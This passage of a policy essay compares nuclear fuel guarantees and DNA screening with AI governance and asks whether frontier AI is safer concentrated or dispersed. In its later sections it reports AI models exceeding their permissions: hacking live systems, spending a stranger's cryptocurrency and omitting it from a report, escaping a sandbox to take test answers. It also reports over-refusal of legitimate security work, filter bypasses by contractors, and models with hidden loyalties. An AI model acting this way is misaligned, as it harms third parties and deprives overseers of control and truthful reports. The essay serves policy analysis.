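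European companies also saw a chance to make money. Breakthrough Journal's *Don’t Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* points out that their centrifuges used about 90% less electricity than the American plants. They would probably have competed with the United States even if it had been a perfect supplier, but the closed American order book gave them customers sooner. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law article, similarly argues that the American monopoly may have been bound to erode but that American policy hastened its end.

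Brazil is the best evidence that distrust mattered. The 1974 closure left it without a firm American promise of fuel for its next reactors, and a year later it agreed to buy enrichment technology and up to eight reactors from West Germany. The German enrichment process never worked commercially. Brazil's navy then developed centrifuges in secret, outside international inspection, and the government announced its success in 1987. The need for reliable fuel does not explain that secrecy. Brazil's military rulers also wanted technological independence, and some wanted the option of a bomb.

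The United States lost influence as well as sales. GAO's *Evaluation of Selected Features of U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation* concluded that no country could use enrichment services to dictate what others did with foreign plants operating. The main American enrichment company closed its last large-scale operations in 2013, according to E&E News' *Nuclear fuel crisis could foil industry’s US revival*.

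### Inspections, shared companies and a fuel bank

Inspection lets a country keep its own enrichment plant while others check what it makes. IAEA inspectors weigh and sample uranium, seal containers and install cameras. Brazil and Argentina kept their plants but agreed in 1991 to let each other and the IAEA inspect them. Civilian governments had replaced military ones in both countries by then, which probably did more than inspection to end their nuclear rivalry.

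When several countries share an enrichment plant through a multinational company, fewer need their own. Belgium, Italy and Spain invested in one such company, Eurodif, and never built national enrichment plants, though they might not have built them anyway. Iran bought an indirect 10% share in the 1970s and lent the project $1 billion. After its 1979 revolution, it received no enriched uranium from Eurodif, and Iranian officials have cited this as a reason to enrich at home. But Iran later hid an enrichment plant from inspectors, so distrust of suppliers can't explain everything it did.

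Urenco's shared technology also leaked. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in 1975. Pakistan still needed most of a decade and many imported parts to produce weapons material.

The fuel bank in Kazakhstan is meant to make a promise of supply believable by keeping it out of any one government's control. The IAEA owns the fuel, 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. According to the IAEA, a member state can buy some if exceptional circumstances interrupt the supply to a power plant and the country can't get fuel any other way. The country must also have its nuclear material under inspection. The bank holds enough fuel to run one large reactor for roughly three years, so an interruption affecting ten reactors could exhaust it in about four months.

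The IAEA's board approved the fuel bank in December 2010, and the first fuel arrived almost nine years later. According to the IAEA, Russia and the United States also keep their own reserves, and Britain guarantees enrichment services. *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, in The Astana Times, cites the Kazakh bank's host plant as saying that no country had asked for its fuel. The bank may still be useful, since insurance can reassure people who never claim on it, but there seems to be no clear case of a country giving up enrichment because of it.

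The United Arab Emirates, the best-known country to renounce enrichment, did so in a 2009 agreement with the United States, ten years before the IAEA's fuel bank had any fuel. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) explains that the Emirates saw no need to enrich uranium for a small nuclear programme and expected more American cooperation if they agreed not to. The United States also promised that no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the region would get better terms.

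Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* examines American efforts in the 1970s to dissuade Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan from making nuclear fuel, and calls optimism about such efforts "misplaced". In 1976 South Korea did cancel its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. But American pressure over reactor loans and the military alliance, which South Korea could not easily replace, mattered far more than any promise of fuel.

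### Most countries with reactors still buy their fuel

The loss of trust did not lead most countries to enrich uranium. In 2025, 31 countries had operating power reactors, and 19 of them had no enrichment plant. Two of the 19, Canada and Romania, don't need one because their reactors run on natural uranium. Several of the 12 countries with plants still bought most of their fuel. For example, Russia supplied the fuel for Iran's only nuclear power station.

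Buying enrichment is usually much cheaper than building a plant to do it. The price fell from $155 a unit in 2011 to $34 in 2018, according to E&E News. For a large reactor using 125,000 units a year, the annual bill would have fallen from about $19 million to $4.3 million. A country with two or three reactors would never recover the cost of a plant at those prices. Buyers can also choose among suppliers in Russia, Europe and China, and store enough fuel to last for years.

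A few exceptions still did great damage. Pakistan built nuclear weapons by enriching uranium, and A. Q. Khan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

### How DNA companies screen orders

Biologists can send a DNA sequence to a company as a string of letters and receive the physical molecule within days. The company's software compares the order with a database of sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. If it finds a match, staff check who the customer is and why they want the DNA, then fill, refuse or report the order.

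Gene-synthesis screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that companies were alerted to the danger in 2002, when researchers made poliovirus from chemicals, and that private organisations developed screening software a few years later. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) reports that the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members commit to screening, represents most of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, and that several screening tools are free.

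Coverage looks much worse by number of companies. Only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers publicly show that they screen (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026, *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*), though some of the others may screen without advertising it. The non-profit Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If there were still 700 companies, nearly 140 could skip one or both checks and the goal would still be met. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep bad actors from learning which companies might let an order through.

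American policy sets the minimum length for screening at 50 letters. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^50, or about 10^30, possible sequences of that length, and an exact match almost never happens by chance. A given 15-letter sequence would appear about three times in random text as long as the human genome, so screening for such short pieces would produce many false alarms. But Monrad and colleagues warn that screening at gene length is no longer enough by itself, because there are new ways to join short pieces.

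### Screening inside the machine

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, where no outside company sees the order. Carter's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* reported that central providers still made nearly all synthetic DNA. Benchtop machines are now more practical, and the main proposal for controlling them is to have the machine send each sequence to an approved screening service and print nothing until the service authorises the job.

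The United States adopted this approach on 5 November 2026. In its 2024 framework, the government had already asked makers to build screening into their machines, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the new policy requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. NTI, a non-profit, also gave $50 million towards the nuclear fuel bank.

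Laboratories that receive US federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesisers from approved suppliers. These suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violations can cost an institution its funding. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* contrasts this with the earlier system, in which suppliers largely vouched for themselves. The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, so in December 2026 American screening is still mostly voluntary.

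Privately funded laboratories remain outside the policy. A Senate bill, S. 3741, would cover everyone who makes and sells synthetic DNA or the equipment for it, according to ARI (2026), an advocacy group. A House bill has similar aims, but Congress has passed neither. The EU has proposed its own rules in a Biotech Act package that was still under negotiation in June. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign companies want to sell in the United States.

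The policy also leaves out machines that laboratories already own. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes in a Chinese news report, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), that it encourages makers to buy these machines back or offer replacements but doesn't require this. Gronvall adds that people can modify DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that the agency responsible for the standards would get enough money. According to Monrad and colleagues, nobody seems to work full-time on securing benchtop machines.

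### Comparing uranium and DNA with AI

AI is easier to copy than either technology and harder to inspect once copied.

| | Uranium enrichment | DNA synthesis | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others copy the capability? | Designs can leak, but a plant takes years to build | Sequences copy easily; making DNA takes machines and chemicals | Anyone with the weights can copy them in minutes or hours |
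| Can outsiders see production? | Large plants are visible; small centrifuge plants can be hidden | Central orders are visible; a benchtop machine is not, unless it reports | Frontier training is visible; running a downloaded model is not |
| Do inspectors have access? | Yes, under treaties, with gaps | The US will test suppliers and screening services | Bank and medical supervisors have some; most self-hosted models have none |
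| Can a buyer trust the supply? | Partly, through stocks, several suppliers and reserves | Usually, because many companies sell DNA | Not with a rented model; a downloaded copy keeps working |

GLM-5.3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Over a connection that carries a billion bits a second, copying them takes:

(350 × 10^9 × 8) ÷ 10^9 = 2,800 seconds, or about 47 minutes

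Khan's designs saved Pakistan years of research, but Pakistan still had to build the enrichment plant. Someone who copies a model needs only chips that are already on sale to run it. Biology is in between, because someone who obtains a live virus can grow more of it, but only with skill and a laboratory.

More efficient technology has also made uranium enrichment harder to detect. An old American-style plant large enough to fuel one reactor would draw about 34 megawatts, while a plant that used 90% less power would draw about 3.4. A small centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Better algorithms could likewise make AI training harder to detect, which would weaken chip controls.

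Nuclear inspectors have another advantage that AI inspectors would lack. When someone removes uranium from a plant, the plant's stock shrinks, and careful measurement may reveal the loss. Copying a model leaves the original file unchanged, so an inspector who found every file in place still wouldn't know how many copies existed elsewhere.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear case suggests that governments should avoid changing the terms for existing customers without warning. The 1978 law changed India's terms in this way, and the June 2026 order did the same to everyone who used Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The consequences could come faster in AI, because a fuel buyer needs years to build a plant, while an AI customer can switch to an open-weight model within weeks.

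The fuel bank offers a partial template for a better guarantee. Several governments could jointly reserve computing power and license strong closed models to run on it, so that a hospital cut off by one government could continue its work. They could require monitoring in return, much as the IAEA requires inspections. The reserve should offer access to the models but never hand over the weights because, unlike reactor fuel, a released model isn't used up and can keep working indefinitely for anyone who has it.

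Even a good guarantee of AI supply would have less influence over buyers than the supply of nuclear fuel once had. A country that rejected American conditions in the 1960s had almost nowhere else to buy fuel, whereas an AI customer who dislikes monitoring can download a model that works almost as well without such conditions. Supply guarantees might keep cautious companies with their providers, but they give a criminal no reason to accept supervision.

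NTI notes that careful DNA suppliers have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, which is why large American companies support a law that covers the whole market. Companies that host open-weight models would face the same problem if only some of them had to look for misuse, so the duty should apply to all of them.

Building the check into the machine works less well for AI. A DNA synthesiser has one purpose, and its maker can design it to refuse unauthorised jobs, whereas AI chips run whatever software their owner installs. The nearest equivalent is a closed model in sealed hardware, but that doesn't restrict the use of weights that are already public. Those weights are also harder to withdraw than old synthesisers, which makers can buy back and which wear out and need fresh chemicals.

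DNA screening can still make up for some of the monitoring that self-hosting removes. A person who gets advice from a downloaded model needs physical material to make a virus, and a DNA company can refuse an order for it without knowing which model gave the advice. But the screening must be kept up to date. Monrad and colleagues warn that AI agents may already make many current methods inadequate unless they are fixed.

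## Is frontier AI safer in many hands or in few?

Only a dozen or so countries enrich uranium, so nuclear inspectors have a manageable number of plants to watch. Some researchers think frontier AI would also be safer with few holders, meaning organisations that control the weights of a frontier model. They expect each additional holder to increase the pressure to hurry and the chance of a serious mistake. Others are more worried about everyone relying on a handful of companies.

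### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

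A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team gives up safety until the better chance of winning no longer makes up for the greater chance of disaster. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the result is:

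chance of disaster = 1 − μ ÷ (e × n), or zero if μ is at least e × n

The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. When μ and enmity (e) are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with a milder enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | μ | Disaster with 2 teams | Disaster with 5 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
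| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 5 | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually make a disaster more likely, but the fifth row is an exception. When teams know only their own capability, just the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Knowing more about the teams' capabilities also tends to increase the danger, because a leader that sees a rival close behind gives up safety to stay ahead.

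In the model, one team wins and only that team can cause a disaster. This fits a contest between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google much better than in-house AI, because a bank that fine-tunes a model to read loan applications isn't in the race. Cursor might have become another team, but it joined xAI instead. Armstrong and colleagues consider such mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

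Later research supports the worry that more developers means more risk, but casts doubt on the idea that developers are safer not knowing each other's capabilities. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two papers from the same year. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that dividing the industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace, probably because neither will hold back unless it can see the other doing so. In the 2013 model, teams have no chance to agree on a pace.

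Companies that enter late may be the most reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people in a simplified race developed AI less safely when they fell behind. A new frontier developer would almost certainly start out behind, though a laboratory game can't show how a real company's board would behave.

Outsiders already find it hard to tell who is ahead. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a stronger model that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic had also become less confident in its risk assessment, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model at the time, and an analyst told Axios that Anthropic could pull ahead if it didn't pause its internal work too.

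### One optimist is enough

Developers who care only about the common good can still do harm if each acts on its own judgement. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several agents who could each take an action that affects everyone. Each agent wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, but estimates the action's value with an independent random error.

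Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then mistakes the action for a good one about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is:

1 − (1 − 0.159)^4 ≈ 50%

With 20 agents it is 97%. The most optimistic agent decides for everyone, even if the average estimate is right.

Publishing a model's weights fits this description well. Once Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, it made little difference that other developers had kept models with similar hacking skills closed. Whether or not the release was a mistake, one company was able to make that decision alone.

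Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents in this position should vote, defer to an existing authority or demand better evidence before acting. In one of their examples, each of four agents should act only if it estimates the value of acting at above 1, rather than above 0. Frontier developers could similarly agree on tests that a model must pass before any of them publishes it.

The formula assumes that AI developers make errors independently, which is a strong assumption because they read one another's research and use many of the same tests. If they tend to make the same mistakes, another developer adds less risk than the formula implies. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility can largely avoid the curse, although people often mistakenly think it affects all agents.

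*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has often helped the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice against acting alone, but they add that people may remember the successes better than the failures. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. The argument for acting alone is weaker for the release of a dangerous model, because a developer that waits can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once they are out.

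The unilateralist's curse also applies when any one party can block something useful, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can. A rented model works only while its developer, its host and their governments all allow it. In June 2026, one government's order stopped Fable 5 for everybody.

### More places to steal from

For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts on security and AI. According to the report, weights are such a valuable target because a thief avoids the whole cost of training and could run a leading model of the time for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, with no restrictions or monitoring.

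Extra copies of a model make theft easier, because companies often guard backups, old training files and researchers' temporary copies less well than the original. The report's examples from other fields include a stolen laptop that held copies of personal records on 17.5 million American veterans and military staff. The number of frontier companies therefore understates the number of targets. Claude, for example, runs on several companies' clouds as well as on Anthropic's own service.

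However, RAND also notes that guarding a particular copy of a model has no value once the model is public. The new targets would therefore be additional frontier developers, or closed models that a developer ships to customers' buildings. A company that tunes its own model faces the more ordinary threat of ransomware. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the security company Sysdig found ransomware that targets trained models on corporate networks, since they are expensive to replace and may have no backup. Losing such a model would be costly for its owner but would hardly endanger the public.

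Training methods can leak as well. In a later report, RAND considers them harder to protect than weights because knowledge of them is so widespread. If more companies train near the frontier, more people will know how to do it.

Keeping frontier models in a few companies helps only if those companies can protect them. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta's account of a Financial Times investigation, reports that security assessments put both companies at or below the third of RAND's five security levels. That may be enough to stop criminals but probably not a skilled government. Anthropic acknowledged much the same in August.

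Other intrusions suggest that even people without government backing can get partway into AI labs' systems. Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Contractors working on Anthropic's data exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks they could reach Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology, and Anthropic learned of it only from an outside tip. Nobody took any model weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Both companies are now hiring from US intelligence agencies to resist foreign spies, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

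### Counting accidents

Suppose each holder of a frontier model has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, and that the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one is then:

5 holders: 1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 4.9%

100 holders: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

For 100 holders to be as safe together as the five, each would need a yearly chance of only about 0.05%:

1 − 0.99^(5 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.0005

In this example, each newcomer would have to be about 20 times safer than OpenAI or Anthropic. Newcomers with less money and experience are unlikely to manage that.

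These figures assume that all accidents are equally bad. If an accident at one of the 100 holders did only a twentieth of the damage, the expected damage would be the same in both cases. That is plausible when the victims are the holder's own customers, since a smaller company has fewer of them, but much less plausible when they are outsiders. An AI agent that escapes and attacks hospitals could do as much harm whether its developer has a thousand customers or a billion.

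Accidents may not be independent either, because many holders could build on the same flawed base model. The table shows what happens if half or all of each holder's 1% risk comes from a shared flaw that causes an accident at every holder at once. In the last row, 95 of the 100 holders are instead companies that run narrow models, and each company has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident.

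| Assumption | At least one accident among 5 | At least one accident among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| All risks independent | 4.9% | 63% |
| Half of each holder's risk shared | 3.0% | 40% |
| All of each holder's risk shared | 1% | 1% |
| 5 frontier holders and 95 narrow users | 4.9% | 4.9% |

When AI holders share a flaw, accident-free years are more likely, but a bad year is far worse. If each of 100 holders has a 1% chance of an accident each year, the average is one accident a year whether or not the risk is shared. But if it is completely shared, all 100 accidents happen together, once a century on average. Whether that is better than separate accidents depends on how well society copes with many failures at the same time.

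The last row is the most relevant to in-house AI. A bank that runs a small model on loan files, with no internet connection or way to act on other systems, can make expensive mistakes, but it can hardly cause the kind of accident counted in the other rows. Treating it as another frontier holder would wrongly add almost 1% to the total. But a company that gives GLM-5.3 unrestricted internet access should count as a holder of dangerous hacking ability, even if it trained nothing itself.

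Counting holders can also mislead, because risk may depend more on how much testing and use takes place than on how many companies have the models. If every large test carries the same small risk, dividing the same tests among 100 companies leaves the total unchanged. The known incidents come mostly from a few very active organisations. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* that OpenAI's models broke into live systems when asked to look up public data, and that one spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. These organisations may account for most known incidents because they have the strongest models,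 or because they look for problems and publish what they find.

### When everyone relies on the same model

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many organisations make decisions with the same system. Suppose three banks each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their errors are unrelated, all three reject only one in a thousand of these applicants (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all use the same model in the same way, one in ten creditworthy applicants can't get a loan from any of them.

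A shared system can do harm even if it is more accurate than what it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, model two companies hiring from the same pool of candidates. When both switch to the same, more accurate algorithm, they can hire worse staff overall. The company that chooses second gets no independent assessment of the remaining candidates, so the first company's misjudgements carry over.

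Moving in-house doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that systems trained on the same data reliably produced more similar outcomes, while the effect of sharing a base model depended on how people adapted it. Models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A hundred banks that each tune their own copy of GLM-5.2 could therefore have much less variety than it appears.

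These studies concern ordinary errors, which become a severe risk only if many essential services fail together. Self-hosting gives better protection against sudden interruptions, such as a break-in at a large provider or another order like the one in June. An advantage of having few providers is that a central provider can repair a flaw for everyone at once, provided the company notices the flaw and wants to fix it.

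### Power in a few hands

A few companies or officials could also misuse AI to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) notes that people who seize a country have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. If AI systems could do their work, a small group would need far fewer people to agree.

They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to the leader rather than the law. A company's staff could secretly train a model to serve them, and that loyalty could persist after the army or the government adopts the model. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

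The gap between internal and public models makes the last possibility easier to imagine. Anthropic has kept a stronger model to itself, and one of the models in July's break-in at Hugging Face was an OpenAI prototype that the company never meant to release. According to Mehta, US officials have revealed that both companies developed software that can break certain encryption standards. In a joint statement on 5 December, the two companies said they had restricted access to their findings. Restricting access was probably the safest immediate response, and a hundred companies could not have kept such a secret for long. But it leaves a few people in two companies and one government with knowledge that nobody else can check.

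Ordinary in-house AI does little to prevent a coup, because a bank with a model months behind the frontier can't counter a company whose secret model is far ahead. Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several independent groups access to the most powerful systems, checking models for hidden loyalties and setting clear rules for their use. None of these measures requires publishing weights. A legislature, a court and a rival company could all have supervised access to the same model, which would limit its owner's power without giving criminals a copy.

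### Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2

Defenders may need models that nobody else can switch off or restrict. The most cited example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 to investigate an intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supports the claim, explaining that safeguards on leading hosted models blocked requests containing real attack commands. Staff ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder in hours instead of days, without sending any stolen passwords or keys outside its systems.

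Five days later, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models were the intruders and that Hugging Face had begun to contain and reconstruct the attack with open-source models before the two companies made contact. This supports Hugging Face's account, but OpenAI did not name GLM-5.2 or confirm that any provider's model refused. The claim about refusals still comes from Hugging Face alone, which did not name the providers and whose business depends on open models. The claim is easy to believe, though, because such filters stop many harmless requests.

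The case supports a narrower conclusion than some people have drawn from it. Hugging Face detected the break-in with a separate AI system that sorts security alerts, and used GLM-5.2 to help investigate it. According to Forlini, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that American companies have no reason to restrict tasks that Chinese models perform freely. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable self-hosted model ready before an attack.

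OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fewer restrictions. If every hospital and small company could join such a programme in advance, fewer would need their own model. But the provider would still have to decide whom to trust, and some organisations would be attacked before they had applied.

The same incident also supports stricter control of frontier developers. OpenAI's models found an unknown flaw in the software that separated them from the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a hacking test. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that supporters of open-weight models and people who want to control the pace of AI development had each, as a group, published an open letter by early August.

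### What the two sides disagree about

Much of this dispute depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Educated Guesswork (2026), a working draft on AI security policy, judges that attackers have the advantage for now. It still argues that trustworthy developers should offer both hosted and open-weight models, since a model downloaded from an unknown source may itself be malicious. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. If that continues, each new holder of a strong hacking model adds more danger than protection, but wide access becomes much safer if software makers learn to find and fix flaws before release.

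The speed of repairs matters because open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by about four to ten months. Suppose a closed model reveals 1,000 serious flaws, and companies fix a tenth of the remaining ones each month:

After 4 months: 1,000 × 0.9^4 ≈ 656 flaws left

After 10 months: 1,000 × 0.9^10 ≈ 349 flaws left

If companies fixed 30% a month, only 240 flaws would remain after four months and 28 after ten. Restricting the best models for a few months would then help a great deal, whereas at the slower rate attackers would still find hundreds of flaws. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reports that more than a hundred signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have warned that defenders have only limited time. Lawfare is more pessimistic about restrictions and argues that freely available models are already extremely useful for attacks.

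OpenAI takes a middle position on hacking abilities. In its cybersecurity action plan, it calls for broad access for defenders, which it would be selling, and opposes confining these abilities to a small number of organisations. The case for keeping the most dangerous abilities in few hands is stronger in biology, where defenders have no equivalent of a software update.

The two sides also disagree about whether anyone can hold a few powerful companies to account. A government can inspect five developers far more thoroughly than a hundred, but those five may have enough money and influence to weaken the rules. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy, which would make oversight harder still. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the leading companies should "be required to do a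 lot more" about security. The safety of relying on a few companies will depend heavily on whether governments impose such requirements and let independent inspectors check compliance.
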